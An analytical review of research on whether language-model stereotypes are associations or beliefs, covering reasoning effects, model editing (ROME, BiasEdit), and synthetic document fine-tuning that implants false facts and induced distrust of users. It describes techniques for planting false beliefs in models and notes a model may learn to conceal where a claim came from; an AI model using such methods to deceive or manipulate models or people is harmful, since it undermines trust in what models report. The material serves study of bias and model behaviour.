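Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from post-training. Developers train models not to treat Black people as criminals, but nobody trains them not to write "cause" after "nightmares", so in the second experiment there was no norm to apply. A defender of the belief account could say that, while reasoning, Claude considered that plenty of women have careers and corrected itself.

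The results for the neutral words don't distinguish between these explanations, because the model had no reason to change those answers either. Things do cause nightmares, so that pairing isn't a mistake. A better comparison would be a pairing that is false but offends nobody, such as goldfish with forgetfulness. Goldfish can remember things for months, though people often say they forget everything within seconds. If reasoning weakened that pairing as much as it weakened the one between men and careers, a norm about social groups couldn't be the whole explanation.

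Some of Claude's scores suggest that it was following a norm. With reasoning, its score for linking men with power fell from 0.703 to −0.247, and its score for body weight fell from −0.131 to −0.719. A score of −0.719 means that Claude wrote "fat" after most of the pleasant words and "thin" after most of the unpleasant ones. Reasoning that led to the conclusion that weight is unrelated to joy or agony would give no grounds for this pattern, but a rule against insulting fat people could easily produce it.

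If the bias is a belief, reasoning gives the model no new evidence about women or Black people, so at most the model used some of its beliefs to overrule another.

Apsel and Jones leave open how the drop comes about. The trained values might guide the answer from the start, or they might suppress a stereotyped answer that the model had already reached. They also allow that reasoning models may score lower only on this test and remain biased elsewhere. That is a serious possibility, since reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognise the test.

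### What models write while they reason

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, examined the written reasoning itself. They gave five open models gender questions from four benchmarks: BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SocioEconomicQA. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and QwQ, which its developer trained to reason. Each question had a stereotyped answer, one that went against the stereotype, and some version of "not enough information", which was always correct. The models either answered immediately or first wrote up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

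Reasoning made some models abstain more often and others less often. The table shows five of the clearer cases. Its last two columns give the stereotyped share of the answers that were not abstentions, calculated from the percentages Pearman and colleagues report.

| Model and benchmark | Abstained, no reasoning | Abstained, with reasoning | Stereotyped share of other answers, no reasoning | Stereotyped share of other answers, with reasoning |
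|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BBQ | 43% | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| Mistral, BBQ | 64% | 95% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama, SocioEconomicQA | 22% | 31% | 66% | 65% |
| Mistral, SocioEconomicQA | 65% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| QwQ, SocioEconomicQA | 85% | 68% | 85% | 85% |

On SocioEconomicQA, reasoning changed how often the models gave a definite answer but hardly changed which way those answers leaned. One would expect this if reasoning mainly affects a trained habit of caution and leaves the stereotype unchanged. The result isn't conclusive, because the questions that a model still answers definitely after reasoning may be the ones where its stereotype is strongest. QwQ is also a poor test of trained reasoning here, since models of its kind usually write far more than 200 tokens and the 200-token limit probably cut it off.

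The results for Qwen2.5 are hard to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. The smaller version abstained on 97% of BBQ questions after reasoning in one table, but on 55% in another. The larger version has a bias score of −1 on BBQ although it abstained almost every time, which is impossible under the formula in the appendix because it divides by the total number of questions. In both tables, though, reasoning made the smaller version abstain less on BBQ.

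Pearman and colleagues then looked inside the Qwen models and QwQ. They first measured attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. When a model gave a stereotyped answer, certain parts of it drew more on the stereotyped option. When it went against the stereotype, those parts drew more on the other option, and when it abstained, they drew on both about equally. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall, but the same parts still seemed to be involved in choosing the answer. The researchers had added the model's answer to the text before measuring, so the answer may have caused some of this pattern.

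Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations which kind of answer it had given. Most probes predicted this well, with or without reasoning, even in layers that paid little attention to the stereotyped words. The researchers conclude that reasoning corrects gender bias only on the surface and leaves it in the model's representations. This goes further than the evidence, because the appendix explains that the activations came from the answer itself. The probes therefore show that the activations encode the kind of answer the model has just given. To show that bias remains when a model abstains, a probe would have to detect a leaning towards the stereotyped option even though the model answered "not enough information".

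Three of the researchers labelled 257 examples of the written reasoning by hand, noting for instance whether it was coherent or contained an openly biased statement. They trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to 27,308 more examples. The reasoning was about equally coherent whether it ended in a biased answer or an abstention. Only an explicit acknowledgement that the question gave too little information was associated with abstaining. Biased answers sometimes followed openly biased statements, but they also followed reasoning that contradicted the answer, focused on the grammar of the options, or invented details.

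The models made openly biased statements only in response to SocioEconomicQA. Pearman and colleagues point out that this benchmark came out after the models' training data ended, and they suspect that the models had learned to behave well on the three familiar ones. They have good evidence for this for BBQ, where models answering ambiguous questions sometimes reproduced the text of the disambiguated versions word for word. But the questions in SocioEconomicQA are also of a different kind. A BBQ question is about which of two particular people was acting irrationally, while a SocioEconomicQA question is about whether women or men consistently miss bill payments, which invites a generalisation whether or not the model has seen the question before.

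A model may write a generalisation about women and then pick the answer that follows from it, as someone reasoning from a belief would, even if it would have given that answer anyway. Pearman and colleagues warn that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Since they feed the reasoning back to the model before it answers, they could test its effect by reversing the generalisation, for example by changing "women usually earn less" to "women usually earn more". The answer would change if the model was using the generalisation as a premise, and stay the same if the generalisation had no effect. Even if the answer changed, the model might have written the original generalisation because of an association.

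### Arguments and their content

Experiments with arguments have mostly been about public controversies. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) uses 30 disputed questions from history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 10% of the questions without the arguments and to 43% with them. Across five models, the arguments never increased the number of answers for the opposite side.

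To test whether the models were just going along with whatever the user seemed to think, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments for each question with arguments from another question. Agreement generally fell, which is good evidence that the content of the arguments mattered. It isn't evidence against association, because an argument about another topic doesn't pair the question's topic with anything. The number of arguments had no consistent effect. This counts slightly against the idea that every further pairing strengthens a link, but different questions had different numbers of arguments, and the answers to some questions may have been harder to change.

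Testing whether a bias responds to reasons requires good and bad arguments about the same thing. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, came closer to such a test by repeating four political psychology experiments with ten models. One of the original experiments varied the strength of arguments about drilling for oil and about a law for immigrants who arrived as children. The models' ratings of the arguments correlated moderately with people's ratings in that experiment, but only weakly in another. Pate and colleagues also warn that a model's rating of the arguments may not match the opinion it then gives.

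In a test of bias, an argument may therefore fail to shift a stereotype only because the model can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. An experimenter should first check that it can, using a neutral topic. The result is weaker evidence that models lack this ability than it may seem, because most of the ten models were small. People's ratings of political arguments also depend partly on their politics, so a model's ratings could differ from theirs even if it judges quality fairly.

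*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models and reasoning models changed their answers less readily. A well-informed model may simply have better evidence against the position it is being urged to accept.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Writing an argument can persuade people as much as reading one. People who agree to write an essay for a view they oppose often move towards that view, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion.

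In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then rate him as a leader. Before the ratings, they told it to disregard the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but the essay still had a very large effect. In some of the main experiment's 900 conversations, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but said they needed more essays of one kind. Compared with an essay on an unrelated subject, an essay in Putin's favour raised the ratings by 2.0 standard deviations when GPT-4o was ordered to write it and by 2.7 when it was told it could choose. An essay against him lowered them by 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations, respectively.

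Association alone can explain most of this. If the conversation so far is full of praise for Putin, further praise becomes more likely. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift, but they argue that it can't explain why choice made a difference. They also had another model rate the essays, and the quality of the essays didn't explain the effect of choice either. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, but they don't claim that it is conscious.

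Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first, simpler experiment but sometimes supplied the essay themselves. The ratings moved towards the essay whether or not GPT-4o had written it, so the basic shift can't come from GPT-4o reconciling its opinion with its own behaviour. Cummins and colleagues didn't vary choice, and they explain the effect of choice only by saying that small changes to a prompt often have odd effects. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, maintain that new data refute the criticism.

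A difference in tone between the prompts can't easily explain the effect of choice. If "feel free to choose" just made GPT-4o more positive than an order did, ratings should have risen after both kinds of essay. Instead, they became more favourable after the favourable essays and less favourable after the unfavourable ones. GPT-4o's answers seem to depend on whether it was given a choice about the essay, as well as on how positive the essay was. That makes a purely associative account of the conversation less plausible, but it falls well short of showing that GPT-4o has a stored belief about Putin or a self.

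The basic shift complicates experiments on bias, because any message praising women managers is likely to affect the model's next answer through its tone alone. Telling the model to ignore the message won't prevent this.

### A fair test of argument strength

No published experiment seems to have done for a model's stereotypes what Briñol and colleagues did with strong and weak arguments for hiring Black professors. The design isn't difficult. Suppose a model gives Ben rather than Julia the management workshop 80% of the time. Before asking for the decision, the experimenter shows it one of two reports:

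- A company assigned managers to 400 teams by lot. The teams that women managed met more of their deadlines.
- A company let managers pick from 400 teams. The teams that women managed met more of their deadlines.

The report about the lottery is much better evidence, because managers who choose their own teams may choose easy ones. Both reports pair women with management and success in exactly the same words, so if only the pairings matter, the two reports should have the same effect.

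Two more reports, in which the women's teams met *fewer* deadlines, help to distinguish a model that responds to reasons from one that follows a norm of treating men and women equally. A model following the norm may split the workshops evenly whatever it has read, or it may accept any evidence that favors women and reject any that doesn't. The percentages in this table are invented and show how often Ben gets the management workshop.

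| Report | Only pairings matter | A norm of equal treatment decides | The quality of the evidence matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lot, women's teams did better | 70% | 50% | 55% |
| Own choice, women's teams did better | 70% | 50% | 72% |
| By lot, women's teams did worse | 85% | 50% | 92% |
| Own choice, women's teams did worse | 85% | 50% | 84% |

The important comparison is between the lottery and the free choice, in both directions. If the lottery has the greater effect only when it favours women, the model may be using good evidence to justify the answer that its training rewards. Repeating the experiment with a harmless stereotype, such as that librarians are quiet, would help test this, because developers have no reason to train against it.

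The model should answer without writing out its reasoning, at least in the main version. Otherwise, it could reason explicitly that the lottery is better evidence and use this to correct for an association. In a separate conversation, the experimenter should also ask the model which report is more convincing. If it answers that they are equally convincing, equal effects on its answers about the workshops don't show that the bias is an association.

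If the lottery had the greater effect in both directions, the bias would be sensitive to reasons, and the simple associative account would be wrong. Gawronski and Bodenhausen could still reply that better evidence activates more favourable associations inside the model, just as they think it does in people. An experiment that only changes the prompt can't rule this out.

### Relations and peers

The human experiments on medicines that cause or prevent illness are also easy to adapt to language models. Suppose a prompt says that an invented people, the Velnians, caused or prevented a famine or a good harvest, and the model must say whether it would choose a Velnian as a neighbour. From the four combinations, an experimenter could estimate how often the relation (caused or prevented) decides the answer and how often the pairing with a good or bad event does, using the same formulas that Heycke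 and Gawronski used for medicines. Because the Velnians are invented, the model has not been trained to avoid bias against them by name. Repeating the test with a real group would show whether relations have less influence when the model already has a stereotype of the group, as they do on average in people.

Peer opinion is harder to test, because models tend to agree with what they are told. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the best-known human experiments on this, in which people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. But going along with a group's answer isn't the same as changing an attitude. Sechrist and Stangor instead measured where students sat after hearing about their peers' views.

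In a version for models, the experimenter could first ask for an opinion about women managers, then report how other people had answered, and finally ask for the decision about the workshops. One group of prompts would report that 81% agreed with the model and 19% disagreed, and the other that 19% agreed and 81% disagreed. Both groups contain the same words and numbers, so mere pairing couldn't explain a difference in the decisions. But most models will begin by rejecting the stereotype, as GPT-4 does. Reports that others agree might then strengthen either a belief that women manage well or a rule about what to say. To tell these apart, the experimenter could add that everyone in the survey had been paid to give the same answer. The survey would then be worthless as evidence about women managers, so a model that was weighing the evidence should stop responding to it.

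## Testing whether an edit to one stereotype spreads

Model editing changes a model's weights, unlike an argument in the prompt, which affects only a single conversation. The aim is usually to alter one stored item and nothing else. An experimenter could edit a model so that it continues "The nurse hung up" with "his coat" rather than "her coat", then check what else has changed.

If the edit replaced the belief "nurses are women" with "nurses are men", the new belief should affect how the model continues every rewording of "The nurse hung up". It should also affect whatever follows from the belief, so the model should, for instance, plan a larger men's changing room for a hospital. If the edit changed only which words tend to follow "The nurse hung up", neither effect should appear. The editing test in the table of predictions is based on this reasoning.

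Testing whether an edit changes the conclusions a model draws is more informative than testing whether it carries over to paraphrases. A link between the concepts *nurse* and *man* would affect any wording that activates *nurse*, so an edit that carries over to paraphrases rules out a link between particular strings of words but not one between concepts. Conclusions that do more than pair nurses with men are especially useful to test. For example, if all nurses are men, then Robin, who is a woman, isn't a nurse.

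### How ROME changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle", and replaces the object.

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, recalls such facts. They ran each sentence normally, then with random noise added to the subject, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its normal value. If the model answered "Seattle" again, that state was carrying the information. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15,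 at the last word of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each word separately, rather than from attention.

ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these feed-forward parts as a lookup table. When the matrix receives a vector k (the key), it returns another vector, Wk (the value). An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key for the subject. The experimenter runs 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the vectors that reach W at the last word.
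2. Find a new value v. A search looks for the output that makes the model name Paris as the city, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The penalty is there so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Change W so that it returns v for k, while disturbing its other entries as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

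C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is the intended output v. For any other key q, the output changes by v − Wk multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. In a toy example where keys have only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, this multiplier is kᵀq / kᵀk. If "nurse" has the key (1, 0) and "midwife" has (0.8, 0.6), an edit to "nurse" changes the output for "midwife" by 80% as much, and doesn't change the output for a subject with the key (0, 1).

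At this step, an edit spreads by similarity rather than by logic. The model's answers about the edit's logical consequences can change only if it retrieves information about the edited subject while computing them and its later layers use that information to infer the answers.

ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in practically all edits, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. The effects can also extend beyond paraphrases. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". The second sentence needs its own edit, whereas a person who stopped believing the first would also stop believing the second.

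Meng and colleagues call the stored items "factual associations" and the matrix an "associative memory". In engineering, "associative memory" means only that a key retrieves a value. The value here encodes a relation as well as an object, so each item is more than a link between two concepts. The name is therefore not evidence for the associative account of bias.

### Editing stereotypes one sentence at a time

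*Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied ROME and six other editing methods to stereotypes in LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The test used 929 pairs of sentences in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, such as "Arab people are rich" over "Arab people are poor". Each edit was meant to make the less stereotyped sentence more probable than the other. ROME succeeded in 95.8% of cases and left the model's answer to an unrelated prompt unchanged in 97.4%.

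Yan and colleagues tested whether the edits generalised by having GPT-3.5 write three paraphrases of each sentence. "Forward" generalisation requires the edited sentence to be more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one. "Backward" generalisation requires the same of every paraphrase of the edited sentence. The table applies both measures to an invented example, with probabilities in arbitrary units after an edit to the first sentence.

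| Wording | With "his" | With "her" |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse hung up … coat (edited) | 40 | 8 |
| The nurse put … coat on a hook | 6 | 5 |
| The nurse left … coat on a peg | 4 | 3 |
| The nurse took off … coat and hung it up | 2 | 1 |

The edit passes the forward test, because 40 is more than 5, 3 and 1. It fails the backward test, because the least likely paraphrase with "his" scores 2 and the most likely one with "her" scores 5. But "his" is now more probable than "her" in every wording.

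ROME scored 94.6% on the forward test but 4.95% on the backward test, where no method scored above 6.2%. Yan and colleagues conclude that edits hardly generalise to sentences with the same meaning. The high forward score isn't evidence against this, because every forward comparison includes the edited sentence, and an edit that made only that sentence more likely could still produce a high score.

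But the backward score is weak evidence that the edits stayed local. If a model had no preference and ranked six unrelated paraphrases in random order, the three less stereotyped ones would take the top three places 1 time in 20, or 5%, which is almost exactly ROME's score. Since the score was 0% before editing, the edits could have removed much of the model's preference in other wordings without reversing it. Comparing "his" with "her" within each wording would have been a better test.

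Most of the methods also got worse with repeated use. After hundreds of edits, their success rate on sentences that Yan and colleagues had already edited fell to about 40%. The rate stayed near 100% for SERAC, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks up each edit in a separate memory.

After ROME's edits, accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two possible answers per question, fell from 69% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 66.9% to 47.5%. This second drop may reflect damage to the model rather than less bias, because a model too damaged to prefer either sentence would score about 50%, as an unbiased one would.

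The same doubt applies to the most hopeful result, that edits to one kind of stereotype carried over to other kinds, typically reversing the model's preference in about 30% of the sentence pairs. The results for MEND, a method in which a small trained network calculates the changes to the weights, suggest that this spread is not a sign of a common belief behind the stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model came to prefer the less stereotyped sentence.

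| Kind of stereotype edited | Race | Gender | Religion | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 32.8 | 33.6 | 27.3 | 36.4 |
| Gender | 33.3 | 37.2 | 22.7 | 35.6 |
| Religion | 33.6 | 33.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 |
| Profession | 33.6 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 34.3 |

The results were similar whichever stereotypes the researchers edited. Edits about religion even had less effect on religious stereotypes than edits about race did. If the edits had spread through a shared belief, related stereotypes should have changed more than unrelated ones. A general disturbance of the model's preferences explains the pattern better. To check, an experimenter could make the same number of edits to facts about rivers or chemistry and see whether about a third of the stereotypes still flipped.

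### Editors trained to remove bias

Later methods were designed to edit stereotypes. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained small editor networks to change a few of a language model's weights so that pairs of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" become equally probable. The networks are also trained not to change the probability of a meaningless version, with "fish" in place of "soft".

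Before editing, Llama 3 8B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 72.3% of the gender pairs. After editing, it did so in 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. But it also preferred meaningful sentences to meaningless ones less often, by 13.4 percentage points in the gender test, 11.8 in the race test and 10.0 in the religion test. In the gender test, it preferred the meaningless sentence in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%. These results count against Xu and colleagues' description of the effect on general abilities as "little to no impact". Their other benchmarks partly support that description, since the largest loss was about 5 points, on a set of yes-or-no questions.

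They also tested whether the edits spread by replacing words such as "soft" with synonyms. Little can be learned from the gender results, because Mistral 7B already scored 48.2% on this version before editing, so there was no overall bias to remove. Editing moved its score to 58.2%. Llama's scores for race and religion did improve, but all three of its scores after editing are within 0.01 points of those in the original test. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the scores may have been copied from one table to the other.

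BiasEdit is also a poor test of the belief account, even when it works. It makes two sentences equally likely without implanting a new claim, so the edit has no new implications for an experimenter to look for. As for spread to other groups, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested BiasEdit on one kind of bias at a time and warns that reducing a targeted bias can make other biases worse.

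Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, compared two copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They trained one copy on Wikipedia sentences in which gender always matched the stereotype, for example by pairing women with childcare, and the other on the same sentences with the genders swapped. They then found the weights that differed most between the copies and moved those weights in one copy towards their values in the other. Changing fewer than 0.5% of the weights shifted the measured bias.

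A bias that can be adjusted through so few weights could still be either a link or a proposition. Comparing the two copies gives better evidence of whether the edit spread. On a word-embedding test that used many of the trained words, they differed greatly, with effect sizes of 0.93 and −0.75. On StereoSet, which covers a wider range of gender stereotypes, they scored 61.0 and 58.9, where 50 is neutral. Reversing particular pairings therefore had little effect on the rest of the stereotype, which is what we would expect if the training had changed separate links. But the model may instead hold a general belief that the training was too narrow to change.

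### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Most editing studies test recall and a few paraphrases. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked for much more. They measured the belief depth of an implanted claim in three ways:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when it thinks longer or when someone challenges it.
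- Internal similarity: the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were quite plausible, such as invented news from after the model's training data ends. Others contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

For each fact, they compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all assume the claim is true. They mixed 40,000 of these documents, including news articles and textbook passages, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

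One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model applied the claim broadly, Slocum and colleagues had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that were given the claim in a prompt or trained on documents about it mostly used it in such tasks. AlphaEdit often taught a model one aspect of a claim but didn't produce a coherent belief.

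The prompted models often abandoned the claim when told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued against them for four turns. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some argued that the other model should accept it too. In a test with another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning also made almost no difference.

The exceptions were mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a claim accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

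To test internal similarity, the researchers first trained probes to separate true from false general knowledge. These probes classified most claims implanted through prompts and documents as true, but again had trouble with the least plausible ones. A stricter probe, also trained on examples of implanted facts, could still tell most false claims from true ones, failing only on the most plausible claims from documents. Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the false claims, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have detected that difference instead.

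A bare association seems inadequate to explain consequences like the maintenance budget. The question doesn't mention baking temperatures, so the model has to infer that hotter ovens wear out faster. A link between cakes and 450°F could supply the number, and the model's ordinary reasoning could supply the rest, but something in the process has to represent what the temperature is for.

Two of the follow-up experiments are relevant to debiasing a model. In one, the researchers held the number of documents constant and compared paraphrases of a single description with varied documents. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions about the claim but much worse on its wider implications. By analogy, thousands of rewordings of "men can be nurses" might teach a model to answer correctly when asked whether men can be nurses, and little else. In the other experiment,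 replacing the respected institutions that vouched for the claim with invented ones, or removing them, had no clear effect. The models seem to have learned more from consistent repetition than from the quality of the source, yet what they learned could serve as a premise. Mandelbaum had this combination in mind when he distinguished how a state is learned from how it is structured.

### A false fact in the prompt

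Prompts can sometimes make a model believe a false fact. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document. The researchers then put a new false fact in the prompt and asked the model questions about it. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

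The original model met this standard for believing new facts 9% of the time on simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. Part of the rise comes from the rule about sources, because the original model's answers often followed the prompt but cited it as the source. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that acted on the fact rose from 30% to 57%, while the share that did so without citing the prompt rose from 8% to 32%.

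When the user pushed back, the beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. But the trained model's internal activations showed little sign that it treated the fact as false. Sutradhar and Roger translated its intermediate activations into words with a tool called a Jacobian lens, and found far fewer words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" than in the original model.

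They then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. Its belief rate rose further, but they caution that this made the measure harder to trust, because the model may just have learned not to mention the source. Debiasing has the same problem when developers train a model against the test they use to measure its bias.

### When a local edit reveals nothing about structure

Even edits to plain facts can fail to spread. Llama evidently uses the real baking temperature in recipes, code and estimates, but editing that temperature with AlphaEdit, a mechanistic method, did not change them consistently. If an edit to "nurses are women" also changes one sentence but not its consequences, the cause may be the editing method rather than the lack of a structured belief.

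Suppose, with invented figures, that edits stay local in 90% of cases when the model has stored a belief and in 95% when it has stored an association. If both were equally likely beforehand, a local edit would raise the probability of an association only from 50% to 51%. An edit that spread would be stronger evidence, raising the probability of a belief from 50% to 67%.

Stereotypes are probably harder to edit than facts for technical reasons. Yan and colleagues tried to change parts of sentences that averaged about ten tokens, whereas an edit to a fact usually changes one or two. Slocum and colleagues found that mechanistic edits worked best when the subject and object were short and close together. Otherwise the key picked up information about the rest of the sentence. Making many more edits for each claim didn't solve the problem.

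An experimenter therefore needs a control, made by using the same method to edit a neutral generalisation in the same model, such as "violins are wooden". The control sentence should be about as long as the stereotype, and its claim about as hard to change. If the edit about violins spreads to claims that follow from it and the edit about nurses doesn't, the stereotype may well have a different structure. If neither edit spreads, the experiment doesn't show how either generalisation is structured.

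### Documents about a social group

Synthetic documents spread better than mechanistic edits, so they offer a fairer test of whether a model can hold a stereotype as a belief. But a much smaller change can also produce a stereotype that appears in new tasks. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein et al., 2025) added one new word to a model's vocabulary, naming a country. It trained only that word's vectors, on 500 paragraphs that expressed a single stereotype, and froze every other weight. After training on the idea that the country's people are always late, the model wrote a headline blaming their lateness for low productivity. The training paragraphs may have made the same point, or the new word may have simply activated *late* and the unchanged model connected lateness to low productivity.

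In *Social Priors*, the closest study to the one needed here, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about people who use AI chatbots. The documents covered the same everyday tasks for every copy but attributed a different main motive to the users. In the prosocial version most users wanted to help others, and in the antisocial version most wanted to exploit them. In the other two versions, the motives were ordinary self-interest and simply getting the task done.

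The copies came to endorse the claims about users in their training text. The researchers had also fitted a truth probe on the original model, using statements about cities and translations. This probe scored each copy's own claims as truer than the competing ones. The result held when the researchers negated the claims, which is hard to explain by pairing alone.

The stereotype also affected decisions. In a trust game, the model has $10 and can send some of it to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return a share. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player gave little back, antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In a separate test, the antisocial models attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%.

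A strong link between *person* and *exploitation* could also explain why the models trusted the device more. Training on stories in which people suffer misfortunes that are nobody's fault didn't produce the same suspicion, so the effect isn't a general association between people and bad things. But the documents about exploitation both state that users exploit others and mention users and exploitation together, so the models could have learned either the claim or the association.

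Some results fit poorly with the idea that the models' distrust is a belief they use as a premise. After ten exchanges in which an AI user had been generous, the antisocial and prosocial models predicted almost the same return, $14.9 and $15.2, but the antisocial models sent only $3.7, against about $8.6 for the prosocial ones. If the antisocial models sent less because they predicted that the user would keep the money, their predictions should have been lower too. When a user made an ambiguous request, the antisocial models also judged the user's intentions almost the same way whether the user's five earlier requests had been helpful or exploitative. A very firm belief could explain this, but so could suspicion triggered by the word "user" alone.

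These models probably had no strong stereotype about this group before, and a small share of the training text was enough to teach them one. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training tokens, the models endorsed the claim 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. Changing a stereotype that a model has absorbed from millions of sentences could be much harder.

### An experiment with nurses

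No published study seems to have used synthetic documents to test how a model stores an existing stereotype. Such a test would need two sets of documents that pair the same words equally often but make opposite claims. For example, every document in one set could presuppose that nine in ten nurses are men, and the other set could be identical except that it says one in ten. Both sets would state their claim without using "not", which matters because Kumar and colleagues cite research in which models adopted claims from documents that marked them as false.

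The experimenter trains one copy of the model on each set, then asks each copy to choose a pronoun for a nurse and to say how many men's lockers a hospital with 400 nurses needs. The percentages below are invented.

| Documents | "He" if only pairings matter | "He" if the model uses the claim | Men's lockers if the model uses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten nurses are men | 40% | 90% | 360 |
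| One in ten nurses is a man | 40% | 10% | 40 |

The locker question is the more useful of the two, because developers have trained many models to avoid guessing a person's gender but have had little reason to train them to avoid questions about lockers. A model could still give the right number by recalling "nine in ten", so the experimenter should add less direct questions, such as whether a shortage of men's uniforms would disrupt the hospital.

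The two claims differ in plausibility, which could make the comparison unreliable. Most models have learned that most nurses are women, so training on "nine in ten are men" may fail for the same reason as training on the false law of gravity. Setting the documents in an invented country would avoid this, but the model could then treat the country as an exception, without changing what it predicts about nurses in general. A compromise is to use less extreme figures, such as six in ten and four in ten, and to run the same experiment on a neutral claim to which the model initially assigns a similar probability.

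If the first copy comes to treat most nurses as men, the old stereotype may still remain. Slocum and colleagues' test under pressure can help check for it. The experimenter tells the model that its recent training included something false and asks it to answer from what it knows. If the model goes back to "she", the documents had hidden the stereotype without replacing it. If the model still plans for 360 men, the new claim has survived a direct challenge, but the old link between *nurse* and *woman* could still affect tasks in which the model has no reason to think about how many nurses are men.

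## Testing whether debiasing by fine-tuning removes or masks the bias

Model editing targets one stored item, but companies more often debias a model by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples and letting the training procedure find which weights to change. The model then usually does better on the kind of test its developers had in mind. If the bias also shrinks on wordings, tasks and groups outside the training, the debiasing has generalized. If the internal state that produced the bias still affects other behaviour, the training has only masked the bias.

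A model can remain biased after fine-tuning even if the training masked nothing. It may store the bias in its statements about women managers separately from the bias that makes it choose Ben for the management workshop. Training could then remove the first completely and leave the second unchanged.

### What the training rewards

The simplest method uses counterfactual data, which is the same text with the groups swapped. For every "he is a doctor", developers add "she is a doctor" and train the model to predict both. If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" the rest, its average loss on the two sentences is:

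−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

Training lowers this number. With natural logarithms it is 1.20 when p is 0.9, and it reaches its lowest value, 0.69, when p is 0.5.

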